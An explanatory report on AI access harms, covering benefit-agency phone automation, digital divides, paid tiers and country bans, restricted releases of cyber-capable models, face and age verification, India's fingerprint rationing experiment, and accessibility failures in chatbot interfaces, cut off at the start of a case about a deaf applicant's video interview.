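# Harms from who can use, question and contest an AI system

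## What these harms are and where the idea comes from

An AI system can harm people even when none of its answers are wrong or offensive. Some people cannot access it, cannot operate it, or never manage to ask for what it could give them. Others are subject to its decisions and find no way to object. Research on these harms grew out of older work on unequal access to computers and the internet, and on fairness in algorithms. It covers chatbots, voice and face recognition, AI agents (systems that carry out a task over several steps on someone's behalf), and automated decisions by firms and public bodies.

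The US Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, is a recent example. Early in the second Trump administration it cut more than 7,100 jobs, over 13% of its workforce, and closed six of its ten regional offices. It also moved more services online and put more automated and AI systems on its public phone lines, as Fortune (2026) reported. *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse*, by Savin, Freitag and Borus, describes what followed, based on interviews with 52 benefits specialists at 32 organisations between July and September 2025. The specialists spoke of "getting stuck in a loop", and of clients who lost their health, their homes and in some cases their lives while waiting for benefits. The people who had the most trouble were those with little internet access or technical skill, those with psychiatric, cognitive or communication disabilities, and those without stable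 housing.

These harms can occur even when every answer the system gives is correct, so checking its answers for mistakes can miss them. For example, an older woman in a rural county might need to send in a medical record. The automated phone line gives her the correct web page for uploading it, but she has no internet at home and cannot work out how to reach a person. She hangs up, her file stays incomplete, and her claim fails.

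The agency's own figures show shorter waits. According to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), callers to its national number waited an average of 5.6 minutes for an answer in fiscal 2026, down from 28 minutes two years earlier, and automated routing and voice recognition handled 40% of calls. Both accounts can be true. Kathleen Romig of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group, told AARP, the association for older Americans, that the "speed of answer" mostly measures the time until a caller chooses between self-service and a live agent. It leaves out the wait for a callback, and about three-quarters of callers wait for one. The interviews are good evidence that the phone route failed for some people, but they are a poor guide to how many, because benefits specialists probably see more of the cases that go badly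 than of those that go well. Nobody could separate the effect of the phone system from that of the staff cuts, either.

### The path from person to result

The interaction channel is everything between a person and an AI system's output: the entry rules, the device, the interface, the language, the request and the process for objecting. A person goes through it in five steps.

A person first has to get access to the system, which can depend on price, country, age or proof of identity. Then they have to operate the interface. A blind user may use a screen reader, software that reads the interface aloud or sends it to a braille display, and a button without a label can stop them from going further. Next, the person has to make an adequate request, since even a very capable model is little help to someone who leaves out an essential fact. They then have to recognise a good answer and use it,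 which is hard when good and bad answers are worded with equal confidence. Finally, if the system has decided something about the person, they may need to contest the decision, which means learning of it, challenging it, having someone review it and getting it changed.

Small failures add up along such a path. Suppose nine people in ten get past each of the first four steps. If the failures happen at random, only about 66 in 100 people end up using a good answer (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). If the same tenth of people fails at every step, 90 in 100 get through and the other ten get nothing, whatever they try. The second case is more unjust even though more people get through. Reality is presumably somewhere between the two, though the Social Security interviews suggest that failures cluster a good deal, since a person without a stable home is also likely to lack a reliable phone and internet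 connection.

Some of the people at risk never use the system. A decision subject is anyone an automated system makes a decision about, whether or not they use it. Bergman, Shelby and Gabriel (2024), in the access chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, give the example of police officers whose AI assistant is worse at telling Black people apart. The officers, who are the users, suffer some embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, but the people they wrongly arrest suffer far more. The output in that example is wrong, but even a correct match can leave a person in trouble if it rests on an outdated warrant and nobody will hear the objection. Someone can also be both a user and a decision subject, like a claimant who phones the agency that is deciding her claim. The distinction matters in practice because a better interface doesn't help people who never see it, and a survey of users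 will miss them.

### When exclusion is a harm

When an agency stops a benefit or an employer dismisses a worker, the person is worse off than before, and most people would call that a harm. It is less clear whether people are harmed when they miss out on something useful. Someone who has never used a chatbot is no worse off than before, and on a strict view nobody has harmed them. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that missing out on an assistant may be consequential or inconsequential, which leaves open when it counts as a harm.

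A missed benefit most clearly becomes a loss when a system replaces the older way of getting a service, such as a counter or a paper form. India's Aadhaar identity system requires scans of face, irises and fingerprints from people who want government benefits. At the US border in 2023, migrants who did not use the government's CBP One app faced a higher bar for claiming asylum. Bergman and colleagues use both cases to show that when a system is compulsory, a person who wants to use it but for whom it works badly can face the same consequences as a person who refuses.

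Being unable to use an AI system also harms people when their rivals gain from it. An assistant that improves college application essays helps its users win places, and because places are limited, other applicants lose them. Very few people can use an AI system that speeds up medical research, but this may not harm patients, who may get a better drug without ever having heard of the system.

Some providers have a duty to serve. A disability agency, for example, owes a benefit to everyone who qualifies, so it wrongs a claimant it fails to reach, even if it never offered an easier route and no other claimant gained. A company selling a chatbot owes much less to people who are not its customers.

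Some writers would define these harms more broadly. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) disputes the assumption that access to AI will become universal by default, and warns that restricted or tiered access would hold back the intellectual and professional development of whole generations. There are reasons to doubt this forecast. Another chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, on cooperation, points out that billionaires and people on median wages typically use the same search engines, and that AI assistants require much less specialist knowledge than writing or the early internet. The disagreement depends largely on whether the best systems stay expensive and whether everyone can get good results from the cheap ones. Until these empirical questions are settled, it seems better to ask in each case whether the older way of getting the service has gone, whether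 someone else gains, and whether the provider owed the service, than to treat every gap in use as a harm.

### From digital divides to AI harms

The idea is older than AI chatbots. In 1995 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration surveyed internet use across the population and divided people into "haves" and "have-nots". Scholars soon found this division too crude. As *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) recounts, early research on "digital divides" looked at who had physical access to computers and the internet, now known as the first-level divide. Later researchers found a second-level divide among people who already had access, in how often they went online, what they did there and what skills they developed. A third-level divide, which *A Pandemic for the Good of Digital Literacy?* (2025) presents alongside the other two, concerns who benefits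 from use.

The sociologist Jan van Dijk divided access slightly differently, into wanting a technology, having it, knowing how to use it and using it. The practical lesson was the same, that handing out devices is not enough. One Laptop Per Child, which aimed to supply cheap laptops to children in poorer countries, largely failed because its designers' expectations did not match conditions in the places where the laptops went.

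These divides match the first four steps of the interaction channel fairly well, but they don't cover contesting a decision, perhaps because web pages in the 1990s were seldom used to make decisions about their visitors. Because harm depends on outcomes, evidence about the first two divides can show who is at risk but not whether anyone was harmed. For example, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a survey of Italian-speaking adults, found that gender, age, education and income shaped who used chatbots, and that purposeful, productive use was concentrated among people with training and greater skills. Its data could not show whether those gaps led to worse outcomes.

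*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), most of them at the AI company DeepMind, brought access into the literature on the risks of language models. It lists 21 risks in six areas and marks each as "anticipated" or "observed". The last is disparate access to benefits because of hardware, software and skill constraints, which is marked as observed. The researchers reasoned that because people differ in internet connection, language, skill and equipment, the benefits of language models were unlikely to reach everyone who wanted them. They also noted that a system that works through ordinary language could greatly help people who cannot read or who have learning disabilities, but only if those people have the device, the connection and the skill to operate it.

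The entry is short, and its worked example concerns product developers, who may find it easier to build for groups the model already serves well. It has no data on people trying to use a language model and failing, which is unsurprising because the text was finished in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The authors also conceded that almost every breakthrough technology spreads its benefits unevenly. Elsewhere in the list, they illustrate risks with a short invented exchange between a user and a model. A footnote explains that they gave none for the area that includes access because these risks do not fit well into a question and an answer. For the same reason, these risks are hard to test for by reading a model's answers.

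Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, worked from the literature instead, sorting the harms described in 172 sources into five groups. One group is quality-of-service harm, which arises when a system works worse for some people because of their ethnicity, gender or disability, for example. This harm takes three forms. People may feel alienated by a technology that was not made with them in mind. They may have to put in extra work, such as changing their accent so that a voice assistant will understand them. Or they may lose some or all of the benefit of the service. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) uses the same three categories.

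The term is useful but covers only some of these harms. Shelby and colleagues tie it to social identity, so it excludes a person who does not know how to phrase a request unless that lack of skill is linked to their social group. They place being shut out of information or resources under another heading, as "opportunity loss", and weak means of contesting decisions under a third, as something that deepens a person's loss of control. The five steps of one person's path are therefore split across several categories. A review of this kind also records only what researchers have written about, so it cannot show how often each harm occurs. Two of its search terms were names of harm categories, which would have influenced the results.

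Bergman and colleagues, who share an author with that review, came closest to treating access as a subject of its own. They describe three situations. In the first, a good assistant exists but some people have no access to it, perhaps because of a paywall. In the second, everyone can use it but some get a slower, cheaper or less reliable version. In the third and worst, some people can use only a system that is actively bad or punitive. The barrier may be direct, when people cannot reach the assistant, or indirect, when they cannot reach a job or benefit that depends on it. For example, if hospital appointments can be booked only through an assistant, people without an assistant cannot get an appointment.

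They also separate failures that people can detect from failures they cannot. A rejected job applicant may never learn whether the reason was a poor fit or a faulty assistant. Someone who cannot tell that anything went wrong will not complain to the firm. The chapter is mostly foresight, and they present it that way, drawing on cases from earlier technologies such as voice assistants and welfare software.

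### Answers that change with the person asking

Worse performance for some groups of users is a borderline case. Suppose a student writes to a chatbot in African American English and gets a thinner explanation than a classmate who asks the same question in standard English. Weidinger and colleagues classify lower performance for some languages and social groups under discrimination, and list access separately. Shelby and colleagues count both the lower performance and the extra effort it causes as quality-of-service harms.

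This is partly an ordinary output problem, because the answer is worse. An output-focused evaluation, which scores a model's responses to prepared inputs with no ordinary user involved, can catch it if the testers think to write the question both ways. But Bergman and colleagues point out that when people drop their own dialect to make a voice assistant work, they also make it harder for developers to notice that it works badly for that dialect. Similarly, a student who has learned to rewrite every question before sending it will get answers as good as her classmate's, but her extra work will not appear in them.

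## Price, country, age and identity checks that keep people out

About a quarter of the world's people cannot reach an AI company's sign-up page because they are not online. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that there are 2 billion of them. Internet use is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. Lack of signal is a minor cause, since 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G network. Roughly seven in eight of those offline could connect if they had a device, the money and a reason to. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income, three times the usual affordability target. In low-income countries, only 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone.

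Use of AI is even more uneven. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 25% of working-age people in the richer "Global North" used generative AI, compared with 14% in the "Global South". The figure was 64% in the United Arab Emirates and 28% in the United States, so neither wealth nor access rules fully explain the differences. But companies and governments choose the access rules, which have changed a good deal in the past year.

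### What free users lack

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, charges for access to Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model for technical work. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists only paid plans, although Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the model as available to "all users". The cheapest paid plan, Pro, costs $20 a month or $200 a year, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan*. AI Toolbox's *Claude Pricing* lists the next plan, Max, at $100 a month and Ultra at $200. Free users cannot buy extra use when they reach their limit, and Anthropic gives priority at busy times only to Max and Ultra subscribers.

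OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, offers a wider range of plans. According to the software company Lindy, they run from free through Go at $8 a month and Plus at $20 to three Pro plans at $100, $200 and $500. When OpenAI launched Go worldwide, its main advantage over the free plan was ten times as many messages. Lindy's later comparison shows that free and Go users both get unlimited text from a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, while access to the large GPT-6 Astra starts with Plus. Plus access is still limited, since OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* places Astra for those subscribers in the company's work and coding tools and reserves a version called GPT-6 Pro for more expensive plans. Free users are therefore less likely to run out of messages than before, but more likely to be using a weaker model than other users.

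How much people lose by using a weaker model depends on the task. Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 over Fable for most everyday work, and someone who wants help understanding a letter to a landlord probably loses little by using a small model. The loss is clearer when people compete for a job or negotiate, because a weaker model may get them a worse deal. Price is also a bigger barrier in poorer countries. Plus costs $20 a month, or $240 a year, which is at least a fifth of average income in the countries the World Bank classes as low-income. OpenAI does charge less for Go in some markets, and prices for developers are falling. Fable cost $10 per million input tokens (word fragments) in September 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and $8 in November.

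Paying users still face some limits. When Anthropic's safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, its apps send the question to an older, weaker model. A laboratory or security team can apply for verification to get looser safeguards, but a biology teacher who triggers the same filter is unlikely to qualify. In June, Anthropic said many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad. It has since adjusted the biology filter and reports far fewer false alarms.

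### Country limits and the WhatsApp ban

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its chatbot in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve companies majority-owned by people or organizations in such countries, wherever the companies operate. People in these countries have other options, including domestic chatbots and models that anyone can download, though running a large model takes expensive hardware.

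On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including its own staff, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a way around Fable's safeguards. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* explains that Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off all of them, including Americans. Selected US organisations regained access to Mythos first. Fortune (2026) reported that the government relaxed the controls at the end of the month, after two weeks of work with Anthropic that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said was meant to ensure Fable's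 "alignment" with US interests.

The interruption lasted under three weeks and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the direct damage was probably modest. The longer-term effect may be more identity checks. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls to establish the nationality of their AI users. A company that could do this could have kept its American customers and shut out the rest while the order stood.

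People can also lose access to a chatbot when a platform bans it. Many people use WhatsApp every day and rarely install other apps, and OpenAI said in late 2025 that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT through it. On 15 October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, banned rival general-purpose assistants from the interface that businesses use to connect to the app. From mid-January 2026 its own Meta AI was the only assistant left there, according to Capital Brief. Italy's competition authority had already ordered Meta to suspend the ban, and Brazil's did the same in January. In March Meta let rivals back in for a fee, but the European Commission thought the fee amounted to the same ban.

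On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before October, until its investigation ends. The Commission reasoned that Meta appeared to hold a dominant position in consumer messaging and to be abusing it by closing an infrastructure it had built for others and previously left open (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). It has not yet decided the case itself. Meta replied that WhatsApp is not an essential route to chatbots because people can reach them through app stores, websites and other channels.

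That answer is fair for most users in Europe, who can install ChatGPT in a minute. It is weaker for someone whose phone is full or whose data plan covers little besides WhatsApp, which is common in poorer countries, where the Commission has no power. Even those people still had Meta AI, but they lost the choice of other assistants. The Commission's case is therefore about damage to competition, and it includes no estimate of how many people stopped using AI.

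### Models for selected organisations only

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a small group of companies and software maintainers so they could find and repair flaws in their own code.

The security case for restricting access is that the same skill finds flaws for a program's owner and for a thief. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the independent developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare. By June the project's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*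 (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. Organisations often take days or weeks to install a repair after a flaw becomes known, and during that time anyone with such a model could attack them.

Restricting access also helps some of the people it excludes. When a partner fixes a web browser, everyone who uses it gets the fix. Anthropic chose partners partly for this reason, estimating that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

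Shared repairs don't fix code that an organisation wrote for itself, and banks have a great deal of such code. In April, JPMorgan was the only bank that Anthropic had publicly confirmed as having access to Mythos, though four other large US banks reportedly had it too, according to Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026). European banks feared having weaker defences than American ones, according to Payment Expert (2026). The Paypers reported that Anthropic had promised to include British financial institutions. Yet after the project expanded to about 200 organisations in June, The Executive Brief's *UK banks pivot to OpenAI after Anthropic snubs them from Mythos access* described nine British institutions, including HSBC and Lloyds, turning to a rival cyber model from OpenAI, which also restricts access but had vetted a different set of users.

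Banks have other suppliers and large security teams, but a regional hospital or a town council has neither. A project that chooses members by how many people an attack on them could affect will admit such organisations late. Anthropic acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. It also expected other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, which increases both the benefit of the delay to organisations in the project and the danger to those still waiting for access.

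Some observers doubted the company's motive for restricting access to Mythos. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the announcement with OpenAI's in 2019, when OpenAI held back a text generator called GPT-2 as too dangerous and the large-scale disinformation people feared did not follow. The comparison seems weak, since the flaws Mythos found were real and the owners of the affected systems had to repair them. It is more useful as a warning that a company gains publicity and valued customers by restricting access, and so shouldn't be the only judge of how long the restriction lasts.

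The delay was short for ordinary users. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. The cyber abilities stayed restricted. In September tbreak, a technology site in the United Arab Emirates, noted that Mythos 5.1 was open only to certain US organisations. Since November, organisations have been able to apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes. Nobody has shown how many attacks the restriction prevented, or that a bank or hospital suffered one because it was left out. Based on public information, a delay of some months for the most dangerous abilities looks justified. Choosing partners largely by country looks harder to defend, because attackers are not confined to the partners' countries.

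### How a face or age check turns someone away

An identity check applies to one person at a time, while many of the rules above apply to organisations or whole countries. A machine usually makes the first decision in an identity check.

A woman applying for a benefit online may have to photograph her driving licence and then her own face. The software first looks for a face in the picture and checks that it is sharp and well lit. A neural network then turns her face and the licence photo into two long lists of numbers, and the software calculates how similar they are. If the similarity score is above a threshold the operator has set, the faces count as a match. She must also pass a separate liveness test, with its own score and threshold, which checks whether a living person is in front of the camera rather than a printed photo, a mask or a generated video. For this test she may have to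 turn her head, or the screen may shine coloured light on her face so that the software can measure the reflection.

A face match can let an impostor in (a false acceptance) or turn away the right person (a false rejection). With any given software, the operator can reduce one error only by increasing the other. The invented figures below show what happens when 100,000 honest applicants and 1,000 impostors go through the same face match.

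| Threshold | Honest people refused | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 500 | 50 |
| 0.70 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 8,000 | 1 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 stops nine more impostors and refuses 6,000 more honest people. Whether this is worth it depends on how much an impostor can steal and what a refused person can do next. If she can try again, and the second result is independent of the first, the 8,000 refusals fall to 640. But failures repeat, because a person with a ten-year-old licence photo or a bad camera will have the same photo and camera on the second attempt.

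In laboratory tests on good photographs, the best face-matching software now rejects well under 1% of genuine pairs. Rejection rates are higher on phones. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) tested five commercial products that compare a selfie with an identity document, using 3,991 people. One product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others. The researchers judged two products fair because they rejected every group at about the same rate, but one of these still rejected about 10.5% of genuine users, with a margin of 4.5 points.

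Older US identity checks use no AI. Some, described in CBPP's *Remote Identity Proofing*, ask about past addresses, cars or employers. A computer compares the answers with commercial records. Young people, recent immigrants and anyone who has never borrowed money may have too little on record for the check to include questions they could answer.

### Fingerprints for food in India

The best evidence on how an identity check affects people who depend on passing it comes from a fingerprint experiment in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, reported in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025). Households there collect subsidised grain from licensed shops. Dealers had long stolen part of it, for instance by recording sales that never took place.

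The state planned to require a fingerprint check against Aadhaar, the national identity system, and agreed to introduce the check in random order across 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries. Households in the early areas had to link an Aadhaar number to their ration card, and a member then had to pass the check at the shop. Because the order was random, later differences between the areas can be attributed to the check.

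On its own, the identity check did not measurably reduce theft. The average household received about as much grain as before and had slightly more trouble getting it. But a little under a quarter of households had not linked an identity number beforehand, and the value of what they received fell by about 10%.

In mid-2017 the state began using the machines' records to calculate how much grain each shop should have left, and cut the next delivery by that amount. Theft then fell a great deal, but many dealers no longer had the grain that the records showed, and they passed some of the shortage on to customers. About a fifth to a third of the government's savings came from the rations of real households, and the rest came from reduced theft. The state dropped the policy within months. The researchers estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point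 during the reforms.

The economists Drèze, Khera and Somanchi called the researchers' summary misleading. They argued that the check had brought "pain without gain" and that one short episode of tighter deliveries did not change that. Muralidharan and colleagues replied that their critics accepted most of the findings and questioned two. The two sides differ mainly over whether the savings of 2017 should count in favour of the fingerprint check. Those savings should count for less than the experimental result, because the state tightened deliveries everywhere at once and the effect can only be judged by comparing results over time. Still, it is hard to find another explanation for such a large drop in theft just when deliveries changed.

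The machines matched fingerprints and looked up records, which is not AI in the usual sense. Many households lost food because two databases were not linked, a problem that even a perfect fingerprint reader would not have fixed.

India has since moved to face recognition, which the central government has required from 1 July 2025 before village childcare centres hand out take-home food to pregnant women, breastfeeding mothers and the families of very young children. A worker photographs the recipient with a phone, and an app compares the picture with the one taken at registration, so this system does use AI. Workers have told Indian reporters about weak signals, old phones, failed matches, and women who could not register because the one-time code went to a husband's phone while he was away at work. These accounts are plausible and agree with one another, but there is no randomised study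 of the new system and no reliable count of how many people went without food. The Jharkhand result is a reason to expect that some did, but it can't be used to estimate how many.

### Couriers, asylum seekers and faces the software does not find

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Britain, lost his work with Uber Eats in 2021 after the app's selfie check repeatedly failed to match him. He sued for discrimination with support from Britain's equality regulator, and the company paid a settlement in 2024. No tribunal ruled on whether the software worked worse for Black couriers, so the case shows that a false rejection can put a courier out of work, but not how common false rejections are. Uber said its staff review such decisions. If so, the review did not save his job, and how a worker can appeal a lockout matters as much as the error rate.

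From January 2023 to January 2025, migrants in Mexico used the CBP One app to request an appointment at the US border. The app required a face photograph with a liveness test. Within weeks The Guardian reported, citing aid workers, that it often failed for Haitian and African applicants with darker skin. The government published no rejection rates by skin colour. People whose photographs went through then had to wait for one of about 1,450 appointments a day, many of them for months. The queue was ordinary software with too few places, and it presumably kept out far more people than the AI liveness test did.

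Some people fail a face check before it produces any score. Wired reported in 2025 on Autumn Gardiner, who has a genetic condition that affects the muscles of the face. When she went to renew her driving licence in Connecticut after getting married, the system rejected one photograph after another while other customers watched. The campaign group Face Equality International estimates that more than 100 million people live with a facial difference, such as a birthmark, a scar or a craniofacial condition. Nobody knows what share of them fail face checks. Tests that compare stored photographs cannot measure this, because they include only people whose photographs a camera has already accepted.

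### Adults taken for children

Age checks spread quickly in 2025. Britain began to enforce checks for pornography and other harmful material in July, and Australia barred under-16s from major social media in December. Many services now offer age estimation, which uses a neural network to guess a person's age from their face. Its main attraction is that people don't have to give a name or show a document.

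In tests by NIST, the US standards institute, good software for estimating age from faces was wrong by about three years on average, and errors were nearly always larger for women's faces. An error of this size matters mainly to people near the age limit. Suppose estimates scatter around a person's true age in a bell curve, with two-thirds of them within three years. If the limit is an estimated age of 18, a quarter of 16-year-olds pass and a quarter of 20-year-olds fail. If a cautious operator raises the limit to 21, only about 5% of 16-year-olds pass, but 63% of 20-year-olds fail.

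When the games platform Roblox required age checks for chat in January 2026, players in their late teens and twenties complained that the software had put them in groups for younger children or teenagers. That month OpenAI began using people's behaviour in ChatGPT to predict whether they are under 18. If the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies a restricted version, which an adult can undo with a selfie or an identity document. YouTube does something similar. Neither OpenAI nor YouTube has published how many adults it misjudges. The complaints come from people annoyed enough to post them, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. Most of those people lost access to a feature for a while, which is a much smaller loss than a month's food.

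### The case for checks, and what happens after a refusal

The checks address real problems. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion from unemployment insurance during the pandemic, much of it through stolen identities. London's transport regulator refused Uber a licence in 2019 after finding at least 14,000 trips by drivers using other people's accounts. Passengers on those trips had no way to know who was driving. A check that protects children is worth some inconvenience to adults. Dropping the checks would shift the harm to other people, many of them also poor or young.

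The harm an identity check does may depend on what happens to the people it refuses. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) reports an earlier experiment in Andhra Pradesh, another Indian state, where biometric smartcards for wage and pension payments reached 157 sub-districts and 19 million people in random order. Payments became faster and less corrupt, and access did not fall. One likely reason is that people without a working card could still be paid the old way. Two states are too few to prove this, since the programmes also differed in other ways. But this explanation fits the losses in Jharkhand, which fell on people without a linked number. Muralidharan and colleagues put offline fallback options first among their recommendations to governments.

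The alternatives offered to people who fail an automated identity or age check can also cause problems. *Digital Doorways to Public Benefits* (2025), from the Digital Benefits Network, notes that people in the United States who apply for benefits online often have to create an account and sometimes have to prove who they are. During the pandemic, many states used the company ID.me, which offered a video call with a person to anyone who failed its selfie check. A congressional inquiry later found that average waits for that call had exceeded four hours in several states. People who send a document instead risk having it stolen. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had accessed ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them in to dispute a decision about their age.

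## Interfaces that disabled people cannot operate

A person with an account, a phone and a good connection may still be unable to operate an AI system. A blind person may use a chatbot by listening to a screen reader, and someone who cannot control a mouse may use a keyboard, voice commands or a switch, a large button that stands in for the keys. These tools work only if the developers have written the page's code to support them.

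The usual standard for such code is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. The current version, 2.2, came out in 2023. Its rules have three levels, from A (the most basic) to AAA, and most organisations aim to meet A and AA.

### Using a chat window by ear and keyboard

Suppose a blind customer wants to ask her bank's chatbot about a payment. She presses Tab to move between links and buttons, and her screen reader reads each one aloud. When she hears "Open chat", she presses Enter, which should put her in the text box. She types and sends her question, and the screen reader reads out the reply when it arrives. Escape closes the chat window and returns her to the page.

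*Third-Party Chatbots and Accessibility* (Deacon, 2026) describes how the chat windows that firms buy from outside vendors can fail people who use a keyboard and a screen reader (software that reads the page aloud). The button that opens the chat may respond only to a mouse, so they cannot open it. If the chat does open, the keyboard focus (the place where their key presses take effect) may stay on the page behind it, and they have to tab through the whole site to reach the text box. Or the focus may get stuck inside the chat, so they can no longer use the rest of the site. If the send button is a picture of an arrow with no name in the code, they hear only "button".

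A sighted customer sees a chatbot's reply appear, but a blind customer hears nothing unless the developers have marked the conversation as a live region, a part of the page whose changes a screen reader announces automatically. Some vendors make the page announce too much, so she hears every message twice, or the whole conversation again after each reply. AI chatbots also tend to display an answer a few words at a time, and if the screen reader announces each addition separately, she hears a string of fragments.

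The table matches these failures, and two others that Deacon lists, to WCAG 2.2.

| Failure | WCAG 2.2 criterion | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The chat button works only with a mouse | 2.1.1 Keyboard | A |
| Focus cannot leave the chat window | 2.1.2 No Keyboard Trap | A |
| Focus stays on the page behind the chat | 2.4.3 Focus Order | A |
| A button or text box has no name | 4.1.2 Name, Role, Value | A |
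| A reply arrives with no announcement | 4.1.3 Status Messages | AA |
| The session times out without warning | 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable | A |
| Logging in requires a puzzle or memory test | 3.3.8 Accessible Authentication (Minimum) | AA |

A chat window can meet the criteria in the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) and still be very hard to use. The criterion on status messages requires code that lets a screen reader announce a reply, but doesn't prohibit announcing it in fragments. The criterion on authentication applies only to logging in, and it allows puzzles that ask people to pick out pictures of buses. Criterion 1.1.1 requires such puzzles to have an alternative that uses a different sense, usually hearing, which doesn't help someone who is both deaf and blind.

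The fixes are well known. *Touching or Chatting* (2026), a study of how blind people learn to read complex charts, describes a chat page that the researchers built and tested with a blind co-author. The page announces "AI is thinking" and then reads out the reply. Each message is a heading, so users can jump between messages, and starts with "You said" or "Assistant said" in text that only a screen reader picks up. Yet silent replies have been a problem for years. Fable, an accessibility company unrelated to Anthropic's model of that name, published a screen-reader user's complaint about them when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, and Deacon still counts them among the four most common failures.

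### What audits and surveys have found

*Multi-Tool Analysis of User Interface & Accessibility in Deployed Web-Based Chatbots* (Rajmohan, Desai and Das, 2025) tested 106 chatbots in fields such as health care, education and customer service, using automated checkers and, where the results were unclear, manual tests. More than 80% of the chatbots had at least one critical accessibility issue. Almost 45% of the issues came from missing structure or wrong labels in the code that screen readers depend on.

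The average accessibility score was about 87 out of 100, but a single badly placed fault can stop someone from using an otherwise accessible page. The audit is stronger evidence of bad code than of harm, because no disabled people tried to complete tasks with the chatbots. It may also have missed faults, since many automated checkers skip chat windows that a vendor embeds in someone else's page.

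*The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent survey, comes from the American Foundation for the Blind and covered 1,070 disabled and 665 nondisabled people in the United States, all of whom already used AI. Its chapter *Harms of AI in Various Contexts* reports that 10% of disabled participants had met an accessibility barrier while learning to use AI, compared with 4% of nondisabled participants. Common barriers were inaccessible videos, training that was too hard to understand, and exercises that required a mouse. The 10% figure is probably too low for disabled people in general, because the sample did not include anyone who had given up on AI altogether.

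Barriers were more common in job applications. Of the participants who had looked for work in the past two years, 42% had taken an automated test or interview, though not all of these used AI. Among them, 21 of about 136 disabled people reported problems other than time limits and device settings, compared with three of about 61 nondisabled people. The numbers are small, but some participants needed another person's help to apply. One blind participant was sternly warned not to have other applications open during an English test, so they closed their screen reader and hired a friend to click the buttons. A participant with a physical disability had to submit a video showing their face from all sides, and needed a caregiver's help because they could not hold the phone or turn to the right.

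There is less evidence on cognitive disability, and it consists mostly of individual accounts. One participant with autism and ADHD described AI training material as "a wall of text". Session timeouts, memory tests at login and animations that never stop are plausible barriers for people who read slowly or lose concentration easily, but the audit and the survey did not measure how often these features prevent anyone from using a system.

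Studies of disabled children are also small. Georgia Tech (2026) described sessions in which five blind or low-vision high school students and two of their teachers discussed what an AI assistant should do in EarSketch, a program that teaches coding through music. The students wanted an assistant that knew what they were working on, helped them find their way around without visual cues, and pointed out mistakes without writing the song for them. EarSketch has no AI assistant yet, so the study could not test whether one like this works. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found accessibility among the concerns. For most of the risks in those studies, researchers had proposed remedies but rarely tested them.

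### A deaf applicant's video interview

D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent, began seasonal work in 2019 for Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax. She earned a bonus every year and spent three seasons leading support for about 400 tax advisers, according to the *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) that the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups filed on her behalf. In 2024 her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion. Intuit asked her to complete a video interview on HireVue's platform, where applicants record answers to questions asked in a prerecorded video.

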